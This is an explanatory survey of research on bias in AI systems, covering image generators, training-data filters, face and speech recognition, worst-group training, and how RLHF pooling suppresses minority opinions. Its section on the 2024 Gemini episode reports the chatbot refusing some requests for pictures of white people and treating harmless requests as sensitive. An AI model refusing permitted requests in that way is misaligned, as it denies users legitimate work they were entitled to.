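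*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) examines whether search results reflect inequality in a society and then affect people's decisions. Participants saw sets of pictures with more or less inequality between men and women. According to the World Economic Forum (2022), people who saw the more equal pictures expected more equal hiring within an occupation and were more likely to choose a woman for a job than people who saw the less equal pictures.

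The 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues included a larger test of beliefs, with 423 Americans. Participants used Google to look up 22 occupations and uploaded either a picture or a written description of each, while a control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). On a scale from 0 to 1, the uploaded pictures were more strongly linked to one sex than the texts by 0.42. The pictures also made people's ratings more strongly linked to one sex, but only by 0.06, about a seventh as much.

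Participants also took an implicit association test right after the searches and again three days later. After three days, only the group that had searched for pictures still linked men with science significantly more strongly than the control group did. This is the best evidence in these experiments of an effect that outlasts a single session. Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results suggestive, because scores on the test were less stable across their studies than people's stated beliefs.

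The later study by Guilbeault and colleagues tested beliefs about age in the same way, with 459 people. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 1.75 years lower than the control group did, and those who uploaded a picture of a man estimated it to be 0.64 years higher. Participants chose which picture to upload, so some of the difference may reflect beliefs they already held. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared them with people in the control group who already thought of the occupation as female. The gap in age estimates was still 0.84 years larger among those who had searched for pictures.

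An experiment with Stable Diffusion is closer to how people encounter generated pictures. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that 85% of the financial managers drawn by the model were white men. In the United States, men of any race make up only 44.3% of financial managers. In the experiment, 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. Each set of six contained a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. Between two rounds of this task, participants saw generated pictures in sets of three, each set for 1.5 seconds.

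The share of choices going to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. Participants knew that the pictures showed AI-generated financial managers, so some may have guessed the experiment's purpose. The researchers replicated the finding in a follow-up but did not test how long the effect lasts.

In another task from the same paper, people estimated what share of moving dots on a screen was travelling to the right. Working with an accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave each answer before seeing the program's. Working with a program that exaggerated the share made their own estimates drift upwards, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

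Generated pictures can also affect people they do not depict. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 Americans to assess applicants for a customer service job. Depending on their group, participants saw some profiles with ordinary photographs of real people, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces. Every group also assessed the same 12 real applicants. Participants who saw AI-generated faces advanced these 12 to an interview 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for those who saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the 12 as less trustworthy.

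The researchers deliberately picked very attractive AI-generated faces, so this result does not describe everyday exposure. The experiment cannot show whether the faces' beauty or their artificial polish was responsible. Retouching had no effect, but it made faces only slightly more attractive. The whole experiment took place in one session.

These experiments support a limited version of the claim about reinforcement, which is that stereotyped pictures change people's answers shortly after they see them, usually by a small amount. None of these studies measured beliefs after months of exposure or tracked whether employers hired different people. Repeated exposure could strengthen the effect, or weaken it as people get used to the pictures. A small shift could still matter when millions of people see similar pictures, but only if it lasts until they make a decision or recurs when they make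 one.

### What the pictures should look like

Researchers disagree about which baseline to use when they audit generated pictures for bias. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) uses equal numbers of men and women. The study generated 50 pictures of each of 30 professions with each of four models, and the gender split differed significantly from equal in more than 110 of the 120 combinations of model and profession. By that standard, a model whose pictures of nurses were 87% women, the actual share in the United States, would count as biased.

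Which model looks best can also depend on whether its images are compared with an equal split of men and women or with the actual workforce. In Contreras's results, Nova Canvas was closest to an equal split. Titan Image Generator v2 was closest to the American workforce, with 75% men in male-dominated jobs and 20% in female-dominated ones, although it refused nine of the prompts.

One argument for matching reality is that it adds no new distortion to what people believe, and the dot experiment suggests that accurate output could even correct their mistakes. But there is often more than one set of real proportions to match. Gupta and Brown found that women make up about 29% of janitors and building cleaners and 89% of maids and housekeepers, and a prompt for "a cleaner" could mean either group. The proportions also differ between countries and change over time. And Kong argues that an accurate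 picture can help keep an unequal arrangement in place.

Equal proportions require no labour statistics and show that anyone can do a job. Vlasceanu and Amodio's result offers some support, since people who saw more equal pictures made more equal choices. But equal pictures can hide a real inequality. If every picture of a company board shows as many women as men, viewers may conclude that women are no longer underrepresented on boards.

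The user's request should often decide who is shown. A school that wants to encourage boys to consider nursing has a reason to ask for male nurses, and a newspaper illustrating the shortage of women in engineering has a reason to show mostly men. A reference proportion is needed only when the request leaves the choice open, and it applies across many pictures rather than to each one. If a third of judges are women, an accurate generator should draw a woman for about one in three users who ask for a picture of one judge.

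### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini generated inaccurate pictures of people because Google had applied a correction for stereotypes without regard to the request. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received some pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers and for popes produced similar errors. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended the generation of pictures of people within weeks of launching it and did not begin to restore it until late August.

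Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world would want that when they asked for a picture of, say, someone walking a dog. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google also said Gemini had become much more cautious than intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

The correction addressed a real problem, since the 2023 audits had found that generators mostly drew white people. It failed because it applied equally to "a doctor", which leaves race open, and "a German soldier in 1943", which does not. The errors were also representational harms, because the pictures misrepresented who had carried out Nazi crimes and the refusals treated white people as an unacceptable subject. Critics saw political bias in the pictures, and the episode later became an argument for US federal rules on ideological neutrality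 in AI.

Two years later, Balestrio found the opposite fault in a newer Google model, which drew almost only white people when the prompt did not specify race. Removing or weakening a blanket correction does not by itself produce a sensible default.

### Recognising when group differences matter

Most tests of bias reward a model for treating groups identically. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that a fair model must also recognise when groups should be treated differently. For example, the American military draft applies only to men, so a model that ignores sex when asked who could be drafted gives a wrong answer.

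Wang and colleagues tested ten models on about 16,000 questions they had written, covering eight scenarios. They distinguish questions of fact, such as the one about the draft, from questions of value. In one of their value examples, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because of the stereotype about Muslims. They separate both kinds of question from tests of association, such as whether a model links women with kitchens. The distinction between fact and value affects the remedy, because better information can correct a mistake about the draft but cannot settle a disagreement about which insult is worse.

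The paper found that difference awareness is separate from other kinds of fairness, and that existing methods of reducing bias may make it worse. For example, suppose a test has 50 questions where two groups should be treated alike and 50 where they should be treated differently. A model that always treats them alike gets the first 50 right and the other 50 wrong. Developers who test only with the first kind of question will see a perfect score, and further training towards that score will strengthen the habit that causes the errors.

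*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation of the poor results, arguing that models may be able to recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. In its method, the model first identifies any differences between the groups that matter in the situation, then makes a decision. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for the answer in one step. That supports the explanation, because splitting the task should have helped little if the models lacked the knowledge altogether.

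Allowing models to use group differences is also risky, because a model that looks for relevant differences may find false ones, and a stereotype can easily pass for a relevant fact. Questions of value are even harder, because the people who write the test decide which differences should count, and many readers would reject some of their decisions.

An image generator could use the same two steps. It would first check whether the request determines who should appear. The request for German soldiers in 1943 does, so the generator would show them as they were. A request for "a judge" leaves the person's sex open, and the developer would still have to decide whether a third or half of the judges should be women.

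## Why models work less well for small groups

Models tend to handle common cases better than rare ones. For example, an image generator that draws every judge as a man gives the most common answer every time. Models have this tendency because training reduces the average loss, the penalty for errors averaged over all the training examples. A small group contributes little to that average, so a model can perform badly for that group and still have a low average loss.

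Suppose 90% of people need a prediction of 0 and 10% need a prediction of 10, but the model must give everyone the same prediction, x. If the loss is the squared error, the average loss is:

0.9x² + 0.1(10 − x)²

Suppose a model must make the same prediction for everyone, and the correct value is 0 for 90% of people and 10 for the rest. If the loss is the squared error, the average loss is lowest when the prediction is 1. Each person in the majority then has a loss of 1 and each person in the minority has a loss of 81, for an average of 9. A prediction of 5 would give everyone the same loss, but the average would rise to 25. The majority gets the better prediction because it is nine times as large, even though the records in this example contain no prejudice and every person counts equally.

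### When more data or a larger model helps

The conflict disappears if the inputs show which group a person belongs to, because the model can then predict 0 for one group and 10 for the other. But the model needs enough examples of each group to learn the difference. Suresh and Guttag imagine medical data on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom about 5% are pregnant. Even a representative sample of 1,000 people would include only about 50 pregnant patients. Collecting more records helps in such cases if the labels are sound, unlike the hiring manager's.

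A small model may also lack the capacity to learn both common and rare patterns. Suresh and Guttag cite research showing that shrinking a model can widen performance gaps between groups, because the model retains what it has learned about the most frequent features and loses the rest. A larger model can have enough capacity for both kinds of pattern.

Neither remedy works when the correct answer for the same input differs between groups. Suresh and Guttag describe a study of Twitter posts by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Some phrases that would sound aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. A model given only the words cannot distinguish the two uses, and training it on more posts from other places would only strengthen the aggressive reading. Distinguishing them requires another input, such as the writer's location, or a separate model for that community.

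### What filters remove from training text

Developers of language models start with huge collections of web pages and filter out spam, pornography and other unwanted text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a collection of 365 million English pages used to train several well-known models. C4's makers had dropped every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues used software to sort the pages by type of English.

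| Type of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

Only 31% of a sample of pages removed by the blocklist fell into clusters that were mainly sexual. The rest included pages about medicine, law and politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read some of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The blocklist therefore also removed a lot of the material it was meant to remove.

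The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the software was poor at recognising African American English on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check C4 pages that the same software had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the pages, and in only 23% of those the software had rated most likely to be in the dialect. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

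Later filters estimate a text's quality instead of searching for particular words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The filter learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then scored other text by its resemblance to the first group. When the researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, articles from larger schools or from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

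Each of these effects was small. Doubling local house prices, for example, raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. More seriously, the filter did not measure quality in other senses. It scored articles from factually unreliable news outlets about as high as those from reliable ones.

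Newer filters had a similar effect on dialect in Deas and colleagues' study, where 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove text classified as African American English than text classified as white mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so using formal writing as the standard does not always disadvantage the dialect. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, suggests that quality filters may explain the lack of such slang in training data better than filters for toxic language. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that one quality filter removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

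Switching off the filters would not be enough. Native speakers judged that about half of the C4 texts with features of African American English were unlikely to have come from a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. Transcripts of ordinary conversation did better than song lyrics or tweets in most of the filters, but few such transcripts are online, so developers would have to seek them out and get the speakers' consent.

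Filtering can remove text in less common languages even earlier, when software identifies the language of each page. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this software is unreliable for many of these languages, and that the usual sequence of filters removes text in them and in minority dialects. But researchers who study filtering mostly count the text it removes, and Dodge, Gururangan, Deas and their colleagues did not measure how much worse the resulting models became for each group.

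### When models train on text from other models

Rare material can also disappear when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Suppose speakers use a regional word once in every 1,000 times they refer to something, and a model that has learned this frequency writes 1,000 sentences about it. The chance that the word never appears is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a model trains only on sentences generated by an earlier model, it cannot learn a word missing from those sentences. Common words almost never disappear this way. Researchers call this and related kinds of decline model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), models in this decline improve on common cases while getting worse on rare ones.

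Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that communities with little text online have the most to lose, because generated text can more easily swamp what they have written. Adding 10,000 generated pages to a language with 10,000 human-written pages would make half of the total generated, compared with about 0.1% for a language with 10 million. They cite an estimate that about 30% of the internet was AI-generated by 2025. They argue their case rather than measure the effect, and they acknowledge that the most dramatic collapses come from experiments that unrealistically replace all the human text in each round. Other research suggests that keeping enough human text can prevent or limit the damage.

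In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured a related effect. They repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had written, then scored the gap between how accurately it recognised men's and women's professions from real biographies. When the model wrote its training biographies by completing the openings of real ones, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round, while its general knowledge hardly changed, and reached 19.4 after five. When it wrote whole biographies, the score rose to 18.8 after two rounds but was back at 13.5 after five, by which time the model had become less accurate overall. The experiment shows that bias can grow before a model's general decline is obvious, but it is weaker evidence about rare groups because women are not a rare group.

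### Faces

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, according to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025). Ordinary testing could easily miss this gap. In IJB-A, a standard set of test photographs, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A program that misclassified 35% of those women and 1% of everyone else would have an overall error rate of 2.5%.

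*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports that companies whose programs did badly in the audit updated them and substantially reduced the gaps. Other tools still have the problem. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5. InsightFace and DeepFace each classified only 58.5% of the Black women correctly, whereas FairFace classified at least 95.5% of women of every race correctly. Generated faces may be a poor guide to how the tools perform on real people, but FairFace's results show that these faces were clear enough to classify.

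Errors are more serious when police use a program to identify a suspect. In late 2025 it emerged that Britain's National Physical Laboratory had found that a tool for searching the national police database returned false matches far more often for Asian and Black people than for white people. At one of the tool's lower settings, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

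According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data regulator, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. In the United States, FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to mistaken matches by March 2026. That count does not show how many of the arrests resulted from differences in accuracy between groups, since a program equally accurate for everyone would also make some false matches.

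### Speech

Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2020 that five commercial speech recognisers made an average of about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The difference was wider among the worst transcripts. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of Black speakers' samples but fewer than 2% of white speakers' samples.

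Newer speech recognition systems make fewer errors, but most still have a gap between ethnic groups. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared nine models and found that Black speakers had the highest error rate in every one. The most accurate model made 4.7 errors per 100 words overall and 8.5 for Black speakers. In OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, the difference between Black speakers (10.3) and white speakers (9.4) was small enough to be due to chance. An older model had the smallest relative gap, but only because it made many errors for every group, including 41.6 per 100 words for Black speakers.

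Larger models do not reliably work better for small groups. Whisper-large-v3 did worse on Indian accents than a smaller version of Whisper because it added words that nobody had said. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), the smallest of five systems made the fewest errors on conversations in African American English, at 28.5 per 100 words, compared with between 42 and 56 for the others. The smallest system had much larger and more varied training data, which probably explains its lead.

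Researchers disagree about how many of the remaining errors come from pronunciation. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, consider pronunciation the main cause, partly because they found large gaps on lists of single words. But they had only four speakers from each ethnic group and tested the systems in 2022. The 2026 study of five systems found that grammar matters too. All five made more errors when speakers left out "is" or "are", as in "he running". Dropping the last consonant of a word like "test" had only a small effect on the overall error rate. Developers who add only recordings of single words would miss the errors caused by grammar.

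Voice assistants also answer some speakers' questions less accurately. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested recent voice models from OpenAI and Google on questions spoken in four accents.

| Accent | Correct answers, gpt-realtime-2 | Correct answers, gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
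| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

People with a Mandarin accent got nearly twice as many wrong answers as people with a General American accent, even though the gaps look small. Both models recognised speaking style five or six percentage points more accurately for women than for men. However, *AHELM* (2025) found no significant difference between men and women in the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe.

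Transcription errors can affect medical care. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested speech recognition on conversations between nurses and patients at home. With Amazon's general transcription service, the median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. A transcript with a third of its words wrong is unsafe as a medical record, so closing the gap would not be enough to make the service suitable for this use.

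### When badly served users leave

Black Americans whom speech recognisers misunderstood said that it made them feel "othered", Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, report. People who feel that way may stop using a product, and its developer then collects less of their speech for training the next version. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this process with a simple model:

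users next round = users this round × share who stay + new users

When a model makes more errors for a group, a smaller share of that group's users stay. Suppose 1,000 new users from each of two groups join in every round, and the share who leave equals the group's error rate. A group with an error rate of 10% settles at 10,000 users, because at that size 1,000 leave and 1,000 join each round. A group with an error rate of 30% settles at about 3,300. The second group then supplies half of the new users but only a quarter of the data. If the developer retrains the model on this data, the second group counts for less in training, so its error rate rises and more of its members leave.

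This can happen even if the groups start out equal. In one simulation, a model began with similarly high accuracy for two groups of the same size. Random differences then made one group slightly smaller, and in most runs the model's accuracy for that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that an equal start is unstable when improving the model for one group worsens it enough for the other and users are quick to leave.

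Their results show how a service could lose a group of users, but they don't show that this has happened to any real service. The process also depends on users being able to leave. A patient whose nurse uses a poor transcription program cannot easily avoid it, so the program would keep receiving that patient's speech and making the same errors.

### Training for the worst-served group

Instead of minimising the average loss, a developer can minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest:

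choose θ to minimise max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_K(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's settings, K is the number of groups, and L₁(θ) is the average loss in group 1. In the opening example, this rule gives a prediction of 5, because moving the prediction towards either group would raise the other group's loss above 25. Researchers also apply the rule when groups of people prefer different answers.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models to reduce the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. This raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. The method worked only when the researchers also kept the model from fitting the training data too closely, for example by stopping training early. A large model can otherwise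 fit its training examples almost perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero for every group, so the method has nothing to correct, and the errors appear only on new examples.

That method requires a label showing each person's group. Hashimoto and colleagues had earlier proposed one that does not. The developer chooses the size of the smallest group to protect, and the method uses it to set a threshold, η. Training then minimises the average of:

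(loss − η)², counting any loss below η as zero

With a threshold of 20, an example with a loss of 15 counts as 0, one with a loss of 30 counts as 100, and one with a loss of 40 counts as 400. Training therefore focuses on the people the model serves worst, whoever they are.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions on 366,361 tweets in African American English and standard English, and had 1,000 online workers retype tweets with the program's help. The researchers used the workers' answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. The new method raised median satisfaction with African American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard English. The workers copied assigned tweets, so their answers may differ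 from those of people writing in their own dialect.

### What worst-group training costs

How much other people lose when a model is improved for a small group depends on whether the model can distinguish the groups. In the opening example it cannot, and reducing the minority's loss from 81 to 25 raises the majority's from 1 to 25. When the model has better information, results may improve for everyone. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* describes a repair to a speech model that cut errors for the worst-served accent from 28.7 to 23.5 per 100 words, and for the best-served accent from 16.1 to 14.9.

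Small samples make it hard to know which group a model serves worst. If the model's true error rate for a group is 20% and a developer tests it on 50 people from that group, the measured rate can easily be anywhere from 9% to 31%. If 20 groups are each tested this way and all have a true rate of 20%, the highest measured rate will typically be about 30%. A developer who trains the model to help the group with that rate will be responding to sampling error.

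The method without labels has a related weakness. It gives extra weight to any example with a high loss, whether the example comes from a neglected group, was recorded wrongly or was planted to disrupt training. The people it protects may also not be a group that has suffered discrimination. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or university admissions.

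Group labels avoid that problem, but developers often lack them. Few services ask for users' race, and software that guesses race can be badly wrong, as the check on African American English showed. Labels can also be too broad. A developer of the police search tool who recorded only race would have seen a false match rate of 5.5% for Black people, but not that the rate was about 25 times as high for Black women as for Black men. Recording sex as well would reveal the difference, but each division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the measured rates less certain.

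## How training on pooled preferences suppresses minority viewpoints

A minority viewpoint is an opinion with fewer supporters than a rival opinion. Its supporters need not share a race, sex or any other protected attribute. A model can recognise a group's speech and writing perfectly and still serve its members badly if they want a different answer from most people. For example, a chatbot may give only the majority's view on assisted dying because it has learned which answer more people prefer.

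Developers commonly shape a chatbot's opinions through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model training described at the start. Minority viewpoints can lose influence at every step, starting with the choice of people who compare the answers.

### Who compares the answers, and what they see

Some widely used datasets contain comparisons from only a few people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared two existing public datasets with their new dataset, Community Alignment.

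| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

If 2% of a population holds an opinion, a random sample of 115 people will include nobody who holds it about one time in ten. Real raters are not a random sample either. They are often crowdworkers, technology workers or students, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*

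Raters can also choose only among the answers they are shown, which are usually written by a language model. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a rater who wants a religious one cannot express that preference.

Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. The answers differed along two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell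 in the region that the models covered. Some of the variation among people is due to chance, because each person's scores are based on about 14 choices.

When a model wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues trained models towards each end of the two scales, using another model to pick the answer that fitted best. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, even when 21 different models had written the answers. With the more varied sets, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same model picked the training answers and judged the results, so these figures are better evidence about the datasets than about how satisfied real users would be.

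### How many opinions become one score

Before training, developers sometimes collect several votes on the same comparison and keep only the majority's choice, which reduces the share of minority opinions in the data. With three randomly chosen raters, an opinion that 30% of people hold wins the vote 21.6% of the time, and one that 10% hold wins only 2.8% of the time.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether answers to 107 locally relevant prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers, which three people judged. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted. This is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would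 still have given about 80% of prompts two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that the answers not picked are often acceptable too, but Chua, Lee and colleagues did not train a model on the results.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a reward, r, and predicts:

share of raters who prefer A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

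If 70% of raters prefer A, the best fit makes A's reward higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The formula assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality and that disagreement is noise. The result is therefore the same whether 100 people all lean towards A but are slightly unsure, or 70 firmly want A and 30 firmly want B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies reward models that have no information about which group each rater belongs to. It proves that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, such a model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

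Suppose there are three replies to the grieving user: a secular one, a mixed one that mentions both faith and other support, and a religious one. 60% of raters rank them in that order from best to worst, and the other 40% rank the mixed reply first, the religious one second and the secular one last.

| Reply | Wins against the first rival | Wins against the second rival | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
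| Secular | 60% (mixed) | 60% (religious) | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% (secular) | 100% (religious) | 70% |
| Religious | 40% (secular) | 0% (mixed) | 20% |

The mixed reply gets the highest reward, even though most raters prefer the secular one. Pooling can therefore favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. The result also depends on which replies are on offer. Without the religious reply, the secular one would win by 60% to 40%. Raters can also gain by lying. If the majority claimed to like the mixed reply least, that reply's score would fall to 40% and the secular reply would come first.

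Borda count also ignores how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 users each lose one point of benefit from reading about it and 20 users each gain 20 points, the information does 400 points of good and 80 of harm, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it. More comparisons would not fix this, because a choice between two answers does not show how strongly someone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices alone.

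The choices also leave out people's reasons. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and every other value was below 25%. People who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it required, with some asking for expert consensus and others for a range of sources or a willingness to state unpopular views. People also made requests that a comparison cannot capture, such as that a model avoid sounding human unless asked. The counts are approximate, because two people who sorted a sample of the responses agreed only moderately. Someone who did not mention a value may also still care about it.

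In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a single reward model predicts the choices of two groups with different preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate the raters and varied the groups' sizes.

| Majority to minority raters | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
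| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when minority raters made up a third of the total, the reward model predicted their preferences no better than chance (50%). Most of the fall in accuracy for the minority had already happened by that point.

### How optimisation enlarges a majority

The reward model in the 70% example still contains a trace of the minority's view, since the gap between the two rewards is modest. The next step can remove it. The developer trains the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number called β sets the strength of that penalty. The best possible solution is:

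probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities are scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose the starting model gives A and B with equal probability. With β = 1, the odds of A are exp(0.85), or about 7 to 3, which matches the raters' 70/30 split. With β = 0.1, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784 to 1, so the model gives answer A 99.98% of the time.

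| Raters who prefer A | Answers giving A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.2% |
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | Over 99.99% |

The Pell Grant information, with 20% support, would appear in about one in a million answers at β = 0.1. Real training usually stops before reaching the optimum, so these percentages are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

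Without any penalty, a model maximizes reward by giving the highest-reward answer every time. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. It can happen whether the majority favoring that answer is 51% or 90%.

A strong penalty can also produce an unfair result, because it preserves the starting model's bias. If that model already gives A 80% of the time, training with β = 1 raises A's share to about 90%, although only 70% of raters prefer it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related problem with methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. These methods measure an answer's reward by how much more likely it has become since training began, which is unreliable for answers the starting model almost never gave.

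Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which makes the model give each answer as often as raters prefer it. In the example, the model would split its answers 70/30 regardless of the starting model. They intend this only for questions that depend on opinion, since a chatbot shouldn't give a wrong sum 30% of the time because 30% of raters liked it.

### What studies of models' opinions have found

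The first large studies compared models' answers with opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. The answers of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, amounted to an approval rating of more than 99% for Joe Biden. The model reproduced the dominant view of certain groups but not the disagreement within them.

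Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries the same year, using 2,554 questions from international surveys. According to *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026), both studies found that training on human feedback concentrated the models' probability on a few answers. The formula predicts this, but the models are now old, and most people don't ask a chatbot for its opinion through a multiple-choice survey.

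In *Artificial Hivemind*, a later study of longer answers, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, and two from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

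Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same request will always look more alike than answers to unrelated ones. They measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, and 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored that high two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction.

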